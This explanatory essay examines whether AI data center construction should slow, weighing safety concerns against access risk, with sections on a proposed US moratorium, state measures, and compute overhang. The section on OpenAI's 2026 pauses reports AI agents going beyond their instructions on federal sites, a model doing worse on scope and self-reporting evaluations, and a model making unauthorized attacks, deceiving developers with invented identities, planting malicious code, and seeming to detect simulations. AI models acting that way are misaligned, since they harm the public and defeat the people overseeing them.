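# Fast and slow data center construction: safety objections and the risk of losing access to AI

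## What data centers do for AI, and the two risks in dispute

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized computers, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies use these sites to produce new AI systems and run finished ones for customers. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the buildout (the construction of these sites with their chips, power supply and grid connections) has grown so fast that people now disagree about its pace. Some people concerned with AI safety want to slow it, because more computing power brings more capable AI, perhaps before anyone can control it reliably. Others fear that slower building would cause a shortage of computing power, and that most countries might then have to do without the best systems.

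### From chips and power to compute

Computing power, or "compute", comes from chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, gives an idea of the quantities. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia chips. Each could do roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for a total of 7.5 × 10¹⁸. The company's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, should reach about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, more than 250 times as much, at a cost of about $32 billion. It will need about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as Seattle uses.

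A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about the same as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips have to exchange data quickly, so operators pack them tightly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates mounted on the chips. Compute therefore requires both chips and a building that can power and cool them, and whichever is scarcer at the time limits how quickly compute can be added.

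A data center's distance from its users hardly matters. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. A country can therefore use AI that runs on another continent, and most countries do, but one side of the dispute is largely about whether they can rely on keeping that access.

### Training, inference and the cost of one more user

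Training is the computation that produces a model. An algorithm processes vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model performs well. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as successive phases, development and deployment, and notes that a developer can run many copies of one model at once.

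The same data center can train AI models or run them for users, and its operator can switch between the two. But a big training run needs many chips linked into one system, whereas inference depends heavily on how fast each chip can move data through its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for raw compute. A building permit does not show which use a data center will serve, and Epoch AI notes that even after construction, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute. A limit on construction therefore reduces the compute available both for training a more dangerous model and for serving today's models to more people, and the developer decides how to split the loss.

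Once a company has written an ordinary program, another copy costs almost nothing, so the company gains by selling to everyone who will pay. An AI model has to compute every answer afresh, on chips that could have served another customer. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, Leicht (2026) concludes that a large market cannot count on its buying power to secure access, as it could with software licenses, because each new customer takes scarce capacity from the others.

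There is good evidence that the shortage is real. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists a developer's options when compute runs short: tighten usage limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a worse product. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had by then imposed stricter limits at peak hours. CNAS also found that the H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost more to rent in May 2026 than several years earlier, even though much better chips had since been released. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. This makes last year's AI abilities cheap, but it is less help to people who need the latest ones, because developers keep using the gains for larger models and more users.

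### The scale of the buildout and what limits it

Five American companies expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to an October 31 report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. These totals cover all capital spending, not only spending on AI. The first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. All five except Microsoft invested more that quarter than their operations brought in, which also gives investors some power over the pace of construction.

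Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's total stock of these chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, using customs records, estimated on October 27, 2026 that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. It gives no figure for the European Union, but *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), put the EU at less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the United States at around 75%. The methods differ,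 and an earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on known clusters as of May 2025, gave China 15%, so small differences between these numbers mean little. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe as a whole, including Norway, at around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, if most of the announced projects go ahead.

The company that owns AI chips may be based in a different country from the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data center in Norway or India may well belong to one of them.

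The buildout has three bottlenecks: chips, grid connections and permits. Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS found that by May 2026 chip production had become the tightest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory used in them. A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, and manufacturers had been slow to invest because earlier booms had left them with idle factories. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity than in 2022. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not catch up with demand until 2027.

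Power and permits remain a constraint, much more so in some countries than in others. American AI data centers alone may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of American generation, but would be a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first operation, at 24 months for a typical large project in the United States and 42 in Germany. Their financial model ranks delay as the costliest obstacle a builder faces. Even the richest buyers face delays. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because capacity it had expected from other firms came late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial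 report card*).

### The dispute

The safety case for slower building starts from the fact that the general performance of AI models improves predictably as developers use more compute. If methods of control improve more slowly than that, each year of fast building widens the gap between what models can do and how well people can control them. Compute is also the easiest input to hold back, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make and that use a noticeable amount of power, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore include the overall pace of AI progress among the things policymakers could change through compute, though not all of them endorse the idea. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown in AI development. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet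 in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. Slower development need not mean slower construction, though, since a company can also train less on the chips it has. Nor would slower construction necessarily slow development, at least for now. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could keep growing for some time by taking a larger share of a total that grew more slowly.

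The other risk, which one may call access risk, is that a country loses the use of frontier models, or gets it late, in small amounts or on coercive terms. When compute is short, developers have to choose whom to serve, and the American government may want a say in the choice. The most exposed countries are those with no frontier developer of their own, which is nearly every country. Leicht expects frontier AI to become scarce and selectively available. He wants many more data centers because he thinks every chip that comes online this year makes wide access in three years more likely. He tells readers who have opposed rapid building in order to reduce risk that they "should think again", but he asserts this more than he argues for it. He explains at some length why a shortage of compute would restrict access, but he never weighs the harm of restricted access against the harm that the safety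 side expects from faster progress. He also names two other causes of restriction, security worries and American policy, which more chips would not remove.

### Slow building worldwide and slow building in one country

If the whole world builds slowly, compute becomes scarce for everyone. Developers train their next models later or make them smaller, and they have less capacity to sell. If only one country builds slowly, the chips it would have bought go to buyers elsewhere. Frontier models still arrive at about the same time, with whatever dangers they bring, and the slow country only loses ground to the others. Something similar happened in March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to CNAS, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to a newer chip that OpenAI, Google and other American firms had already ordered.

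The distinction is clearest while chips are the bottleneck. When power is short, a blocked site may leave some chips with nowhere to run, which lowers the world's total compute. Over time, companies that expect to lack power also order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. Germany can slow its construction without slowing the world's, but a country that hosts 72% of the world's AI compute cannot, at least until builders find land, power and permits elsewhere.

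A person may therefore want faster building in one place without wanting more compute overall. Phillips-Robins and colleagues take roughly this position, asking for a shift in relative progress toward democracies and saying explicitly that an overall acceleration is not what is needed.

### Speed, location, ownership and use

People object to data centers on safety grounds for different reasons. Some object to the speed of construction, and only slower overall growth will satisfy them. This objection conflicts most directly with maintaining access to AI.

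Other objectors worry about where data centers are built. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, and a poorly guarded site makes theft easier. Thousands of workers from many firms pass through a gigawatt-scale construction site, vetting them all is hard, and the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Leicht, who is enthusiastic about building, concedes that many countries outside the United States have not begun to think about securing data centers. These objectors could accept just as much compute in a safer place, but that doesn't help a country that wants to host some and has no such place to offer.

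Another worry is that a handful of companies or an authoritarian government will own the data centers and so control a technology everyone depends on. More construction by other owners might reduce this risk, and a general halt could increase it by protecting those who already have chips from competition.

Objections to how data centers are used concern what the chips compute. Sastry and colleagues discuss several remedies that would not restrict construction, including mandatory reports to governments on the compute used for training and arrangements that require several parties to consent to a risky training run. A cap on the largest training runs might even widen access to AI by freeing chips for inference. Compliance would be hard to verify, however, because outsiders can tell little about the work inside a data center.

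Neighbors' complaints about electricity bills, water and noise are separate from these two risks. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes a homeowner who blames AI for her rising energy bill. Her complaint would end if the company paid for its own grid connection or built in another county, but moving the data center wouldn't help someone who fears the models themselves. A local refusal still delays a project, just as a safety law does, so it affects both risks.

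## The proposed US moratorium on AI data centers

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to halt AI data center construction across the United States. A moratorium of this kind is a legal halt that lasts until a set date or until certain conditions are met. Many American towns had already imposed one, mostly over electricity, water and noise. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez share those complaints, but they also want to slow AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Unlike a halt in Germany, an American one could slow data center construction worldwide.

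Congress has not voted on the moratorium. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) went to the Commerce Committee on the day of the announcement. The House version followed on June 24. It had nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), also to Foreign Affairs, probably because it restricts exports. Both versions were still in committee in early December. They lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

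### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's text defines an AI data center as a site under common ownership or operation, including its buildings, equipment and server racks, that meets either of two tests. The first is that it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that it can draw more than 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid. Adjoining sites of the same company count as one, so a builder could not avoid the second test by splitting a project into two 19-megawatt sites.

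Twenty megawatts is a low threshold for frontier AI. It is about a fiftieth of what OpenAI's site in Abilene will need, and enough to power fewer than 200 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The threshold of 20 kilowatts per rack better distinguishes AI sites from ordinary data centers, where a rack uses around 10 kilowatts.

From the day of enactment, no construction or upgrading could "commence or proceed", so projects that are already half built would have to stop. Texas alone has two very large ones, the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which will mostly serve Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Finished data centers could keep running, and developers could keep training new models in them.

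The bill also doesn't define "upgrading", and how strict the halt would be depends on what that word covers. Server racks are part of a data center under the bill's definition, so replacing old racks with new ones seems to count as upgrading. If it does, American compute would stay near its present level and then shrink as chips wore out. Otherwise, operators could keep installing better chips in existing buildings, and compute would keep growing, though more slowly.

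### The warnings it cites and the conditions for lifting it

The bill opens with warnings about AI, many of them from people who run AI companies. Six of the ten items in its list of dangers concern jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for instance, expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The most serious item is from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Another list, of calls for regulation or a pause, includes an open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and a later appeal to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both documents concern the development of models, and neither calls for a halt to data center construction.

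The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to ensure that workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

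Only the product review deals with the safety of the models, and it starts at release. A developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only inside the company would not need approval. That is a serious gap for people who worry about losing control of AI, since a model can do harm, or someone can steal it, before any customer sees it. The conditions also don't limit training runs. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports covering eleven kinds of information about each data center, from noise and cooling chemicals to wages, but not the number of chips, their security or the work they do. The bill therefore relies almost entirely on the halt itself to limit dangerous training, and the laws that would end the halt would do little to limit it afterward.

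### The export clause and countries that depend on American chips

From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would also have to block exports of AI computing hardware to every country without laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. The sponsors want this to stop a global race in which each country builds because the others do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would support a slowdown if other countries joined in. The bill quotes them, but it would start the American halt without waiting for other countries and use the export ban to make them follow.

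The clause covers all semiconductors, not just advanced chips, and any product containing them, including computers, storage and networking equipment. It applies if the buyer intends to use the items in an AI data center or to train or run models at scale. It covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country, with no exception for allies.

Hardly any country could meet the test on the first day, because even the United States has not passed the laws in question. A government might adopt strict safety reviews and still fail because it subsidized a data center or did not require union labor. Much would depend on how generously the Secretary interpreted the word "comparable", for which the bill sets no standard. An administration that wanted something else from a country, such as a trade concession, could demand it in exchange for a favorable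 interpretation.

Suppose a German company is halfway through building a data center for Nvidia chips when the bill becomes law. Deliveries would stop, though the company could keep using the chips it had already installed. Microsoft or Amazon would be in the same position with a site in Germany, because the ban depends on where the hardware goes, not who owns it. The German company could wait for its own parliament to pass comparable laws, look for chips that American law doesn't cover, or rent computing power in the United States.

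Renting would remain legal, because the clause restricts hardware, not services used over the internet. Most countries already reach frontier models this way, so their citizens would notice no immediate change. But as demand grew, German customers would compete with American ones for a nearly fixed supply, because American data centers could not expand either. Leicht's point that every new customer takes capacity from the others would then fully apply. The distribution of compute would stay roughly as it is now, with most of it in the United States. European projects meant to raise capacity about tenfold by 2031 would need other chips or stand empty.

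The end of the halt might make matters worse for these countries. American companies could build again once Congress had passed its safeguards, but the export ban has no end date and would still apply to any country that had not passed comparable laws. The United States could then add computing capacity while those countries remained cut off from American chips. China would lose less than Germany or Japan, because it makes AI chips itself and already has limited access to American ones. It might also gain customers in the countries that the ban cut off.

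The export clause directly creates access risk, but removing it would weaken the safety case for the bill. Chips that American builders could no longer install would go to buyers abroad, and much of the slowdown would disappear. A narrower clause might do less damage. For example, it could require only comparable safety rules from foreign governments and leave labor and subsidies to them, or it could reserve part of existing American capacity for users abroad, but the bill does neither.

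### Objections and replies

One safety objection is that the bill leaves every existing data center running. Developers could train more dangerous models on the chips they have, and the leading ones could still take a larger share of existing compute. Supporters can answer that they want to stop growth. At last year's rate, raw AI compute would grow almost sevenfold in two more years. It is uncertain how much delay a halt would cause, but it could reduce access well before it slowed the most dangerous work, which counts against the bill. A developer short of compute can protect its training runs by serving fewer customers, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

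The definition also covers facilities that have little to do with frontier AI. A large cloud data center that hosts shops, banks and government records would qualify if it had liquid cooling, and so would a laboratory's 25-megawatt supercomputer used only to simulate the weather. The test based on use has no minimum size. Outsiders can rarely tell what a data center is computing, so a definition based only on declared use would be easy to evade. This justifies a test based on equipment, but not the absence of exemptions like those in New York's order for research, education and medical care.

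The objection that construction would move abroad is strong against a moratorium in one state, or a federal one that did not restrict exports. The bill's export clause answers much of this objection, though it harms other countries as described above, and it cannot stop the construction of data centers that use Chinese chips. The more capable those chips become, the more the moratorium would shift AI development to China instead of slowing it. Someone who trusts Chinese developers less than American ones could reasonably think the bill makes the world more dangerous, even if total compute grew more slowly.

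The conditions also raise a political problem. They tie AI safety to wages, subsidies, climate policy and local control, and all the co-sponsors at the House introduction were Democrats. A Republican who feared a loss of control over AI would have to accept a long progressive program to vote for the halt. Even if Congress settled the safety question, it would still have to resolve the other issues or rewrite the law before anyone could build.

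Supporters may reply that safety alone has never won a majority, and that neighbors angry about their bills bring votes. They have a point, but the alliance is fragile. The economist Matt Hasan, quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), calls a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response" and would have developers pay for the power plants and grid connections they need. He also distinguishes people who demand accountability from those ready to stop construction nationally. Congress has already considered ways to satisfy the first group. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a bill to make technology companies pay for their own power. President Donald Trump said he would have signed it, but it failed in the Senate. If a similar bill passed, many opponents of data centers would have what they wanted, and construction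 could continue at full speed.

A person can want slower AI and still reject this bill. Someone who mainly fears dangerous training runs would be better served by a cap on those runs, or by the reporting rules that Sastry and colleagues discuss, than by a halt that also takes chips away from hospitals and schools. Someone who wants all the major powers to slow down together, as Hassabis and Amodei said they did, may see little use in an American halt without China's agreement.

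The case for the bill is that those better instruments do not exist yet. Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI, and Ocasio-Cortez wants to stop the expansion until there is a framework for dealing with what she calls its "existential harm". Construction is visible to inspectors, and the government can halt it now, without first working out how to test a model or define a dangerous training run. A halt would also change the bargaining, because companies that now have reason to resist regulation would need Congress to pass some before they could build again. This is the best argument for the bill, but it depends on Congress being able to agree on the safeguards. If it could not, the temporary halt would become permanent, or a later Congress would repeal it and leave no safeguards in place.

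### The state measures in Maine and New York

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide halt, in April 2026. The bill would have barred state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, while a 13-member council studied where to put them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Her veto message (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026) quotes the bill's purposes, which do not include AI safety: to protect people who pay electricity bills, keep the grid reliable, limit environmental damage and steer economic development.

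It played no part in the veto either. Mills wrote that a moratorium was appropriate and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project in the town of Jay, where a paper mill closed in 2023. The developers expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Support in the legislature was well short of the two-thirds needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). One project with strong local backing was enough to block the bill, which suggests that it is hard to keep a moratorium free of exceptions.

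New York's legislature went further on June 4, passing a one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On July 14, while the bill still awaited her decision, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order that pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not affect local permits or applications that the state had already judged complete, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). In May, projects with nearly 12 gigawatts of demand were waiting for a grid connection in New York, so the order could affect a lot of capacity if developers had meant to build all of them.

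Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when a state agency completes a study of energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The study does not cover the safety of AI models either. In September, Hochul announced transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements, which Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, describes as rules for data center developers and operators. They are separate from the permit pause, which would end when the study is complete, whether or not AI models had become safer.

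Either state measure would affect the worldwide pace of AI mainly if many other states did the same. A company that cannot build in New York can look for a state that still issues permits and train the same models there. The harm to foreign users is therefore also small. Only the federal bill would both slow AI across the whole country and stop the hardware from going elsewhere.

### Public opinion and the November 2026 elections

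Opposition to data centers is broad. Stanciuc reports that in an NBC News exit poll from the November 3, 2026 elections, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

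These figures don't show why people object. The exit poll combined AI and data centers in a single question, so a voter who feared for her job and one who disliked the noise of cooling fans could give the same answer. Trapnell lists voters' worries about water and electricity demand, land use, noise and pressure on the local grid. Stanciuc also mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. Many people may both object to data centers and want safe AI, but wanting safe AI is not in itself a reason to oppose a data center, and it would be a mistake to count the 76% as supporters of slower AI.

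Local voters also took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers across 10 states. Several Ohio towns banned sites above 25 megawatts, and others banned data centers outright. In Piqua, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Ballot measures like these tend to arise where a project has already caused a dispute, so they are a poor guide to national opinion. They can still delay particular projects, whatever the voters' reasons.

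The November elections changed the politics of a moratorium more than the law. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found little support in Congress for a halt. In November, the Democrats won both chambers. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the lawmakers most in favor of faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium that would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott himself had told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing data center permits. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If enough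 of them act, they could slow the national buildout without a federal law or an export ban.

The federal bill has also gained supporters. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium in the week after the elections. He is one of the few politicians with a record on both electricity costs and AI safety. In February he co-sponsored a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs, and after an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face in July he opened an investigation into OpenAI and questioned experts about AI agents that escape control. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that on November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, at an event hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee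 that controls which bills reach the House floor, criticized the White House for being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy costs, the grid, and air and water.

The moratorium is still unlikely to pass in the near term. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed on November 18 (Patteson and Merino, 2026, *Daily on Energy*). He will lose the chairmanship in January, but Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A law that makes developers pay for their own power is more likely to pass, since it appeals to both parties and Trump has already endorsed one version. It would address voters' most common complaint but barely change the speed of AI development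 or other countries' access to chips.

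## The dispute over pausing AI development

A data center moratorium is one way to pause AI development. A company can also stop training a model, and governments can agree to limit the computing power anyone may use for training. Supporters of these measures share an argument about speed. Opponents dispute parts of that argument and question whether a pause in practice would resemble the one supporters want.

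### How speed may raise the risk

More compute lets a developer train larger models and test more ideas, and the resulting models can then help develop the next ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that once AI systems can do AI research on their own, each generation would speed up work on the next, and AI far beyond human ability might follow within months or a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Some forecasters they cite put the median date for AI systems doing AI research on their own between 2028 and 2033. Developers would need compute both to train a capable model and to run many copies of it as researchers.

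Safety work would have to keep up with new models. Much of it is alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend and accept human oversight. Engineers have to align a model by repeatedly training and observing it, because its behavior comes from billions of weights that nobody can read in any detail, not from lines of code they could correct. If a thorough round of tests takes six months and a new generation of models appears every year, testers have another six months to act on what they find. If a new generation appears every six months, their results are out of date as soon as they finish, and legislatures are even slower than testers.

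AI can speed up safety work too. In its statement of August 18, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI says it expects models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models. Scher and colleagues doubt that this approach will work for alignment, because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. The case against speed therefore depends on whether safety work accelerates as much as the rest of AI research, and nobody has shown that it will.

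Large investments in data centers also make a pause harder. A company that has borrowed billions to build them needs revenue to repay its lenders, and its investors, suppliers and workers will oppose anything that cuts that revenue. Each year of building makes a halt more expensive. These obstacles apply mainly to a halt on the use of AI. If a government limited only the training of stronger models, finished data centers could still earn money by running existing models, though perhaps less than their owners had hoped.

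### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Safety problems repeatedly delayed work at OpenAI in the summer and fall of 2026. The company first halted development in July, after its AI was involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. On August 7, it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

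According to the August 18 statement, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Until then, its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

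This monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can use at most about 83% of them for the monitored work. The scarcer compute is, the more a company gives up by running such safeguards, so slower construction could work against safety in this respect.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports another halt in late September, when the company stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, the agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

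On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of its authorization and one of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A model that oversteps its task and then misreports it is hard to supervise. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the decision delayed it by only weeks.

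Models already on the market also had problems. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It invented identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

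These events are good evidence that safety work at a leading developer had fallen behind its models, but weaker evidence for building data centers more slowly. OpenAI stopped training with its chips in place and could have done the same with twice as many. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival developers at a staff meeting. Meanwhile, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users were straining its capacity. More chips would have helped its customers but would not have made the model safer.

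### Compute overhang

In the week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risks should oppose a pause. He thinks that AI is developing under unusually fortunate conditions and that a pause would put them at risk.

One of these conditions is a small compute overhang, meaning a small stock of unused chips, power or better methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once a limit ends. Hardware already limits what developers' methods can do, so developers cannot advance suddenly without first building more. This gives people time to notice and fix problems between generations. Governments also need to watch only a few very large companies.

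Supporters of a pause have replied that overhang hardly matters compared with the acceleration they expect once AI takes over AI research. But automated research would make an overhang more dangerous, because whoever has idle chips at the end of a pause can run more automated researchers on them. Leicht's argument counts against a pause only if the pause itself creates an overhang. Otherwise, if construction sets the pace of AI, slower construction would slow AI, which is what his opponents want.

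An example with invented numbers shows when it would. "Effective compute" here means the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The world starts with 100 units of hardware, and this amount normally doubles every year. Methods become three times as efficient each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, so effective compute normally grows sixfold a year. Construction then stops for one year and resumes.

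| What happens during the halt | Effective compute after one year | After two years | Delay remaining after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 600 | 3,600 | none |
| Chips pile up, methods improve | 300 | 3,600 | none |
| Chip production stops, methods improve | 300 | 1,800 | about 4.6 months |
| Chip production and methods both stop | 100 | 600 | 12 months |

If chipmakers keep producing during the year-long halt, builders with sites and power ready can install that year's chips together with the new ones when the halt ends. Hardware then goes from 100 to 400 units in a single year, and effective compute rises twelvefold instead of sixfold, reaching the level it would have reached without the halt. Effective compute also takes just under nine months, instead of twelve, to grow from 600 to 3,600. This leaves safety researchers less time with the models in between, though they have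 had longer with the weaker ones.

If chip production stops too, hardware reaches only 200 units after two years and effective compute reaches 1,800. Catching up requires doubling that, which at sixfold annual growth takes ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years, or 4.6 months. This delay is permanent but much shorter than the halt, because methods keep improving during it. Only a halt that also froze methods would cause a full year's delay. In practice, research would probably slow somewhat, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

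Chipmakers would be unlikely to keep stockpiling chips, which lose value each year, if they expected a long pause, but they might during a short one. A brief pause with a known end date is therefore the most likely to be offset by the chips stockpiled during it.

Pausing training while construction continues would create an even larger overhang. In the example, developers would have 200 units of hardware when the pause ended and methods three times as efficient, so they could go from 100 to 600 at once. OpenAI's halts were too short for much of this to happen.

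### Competing companies and rival countries

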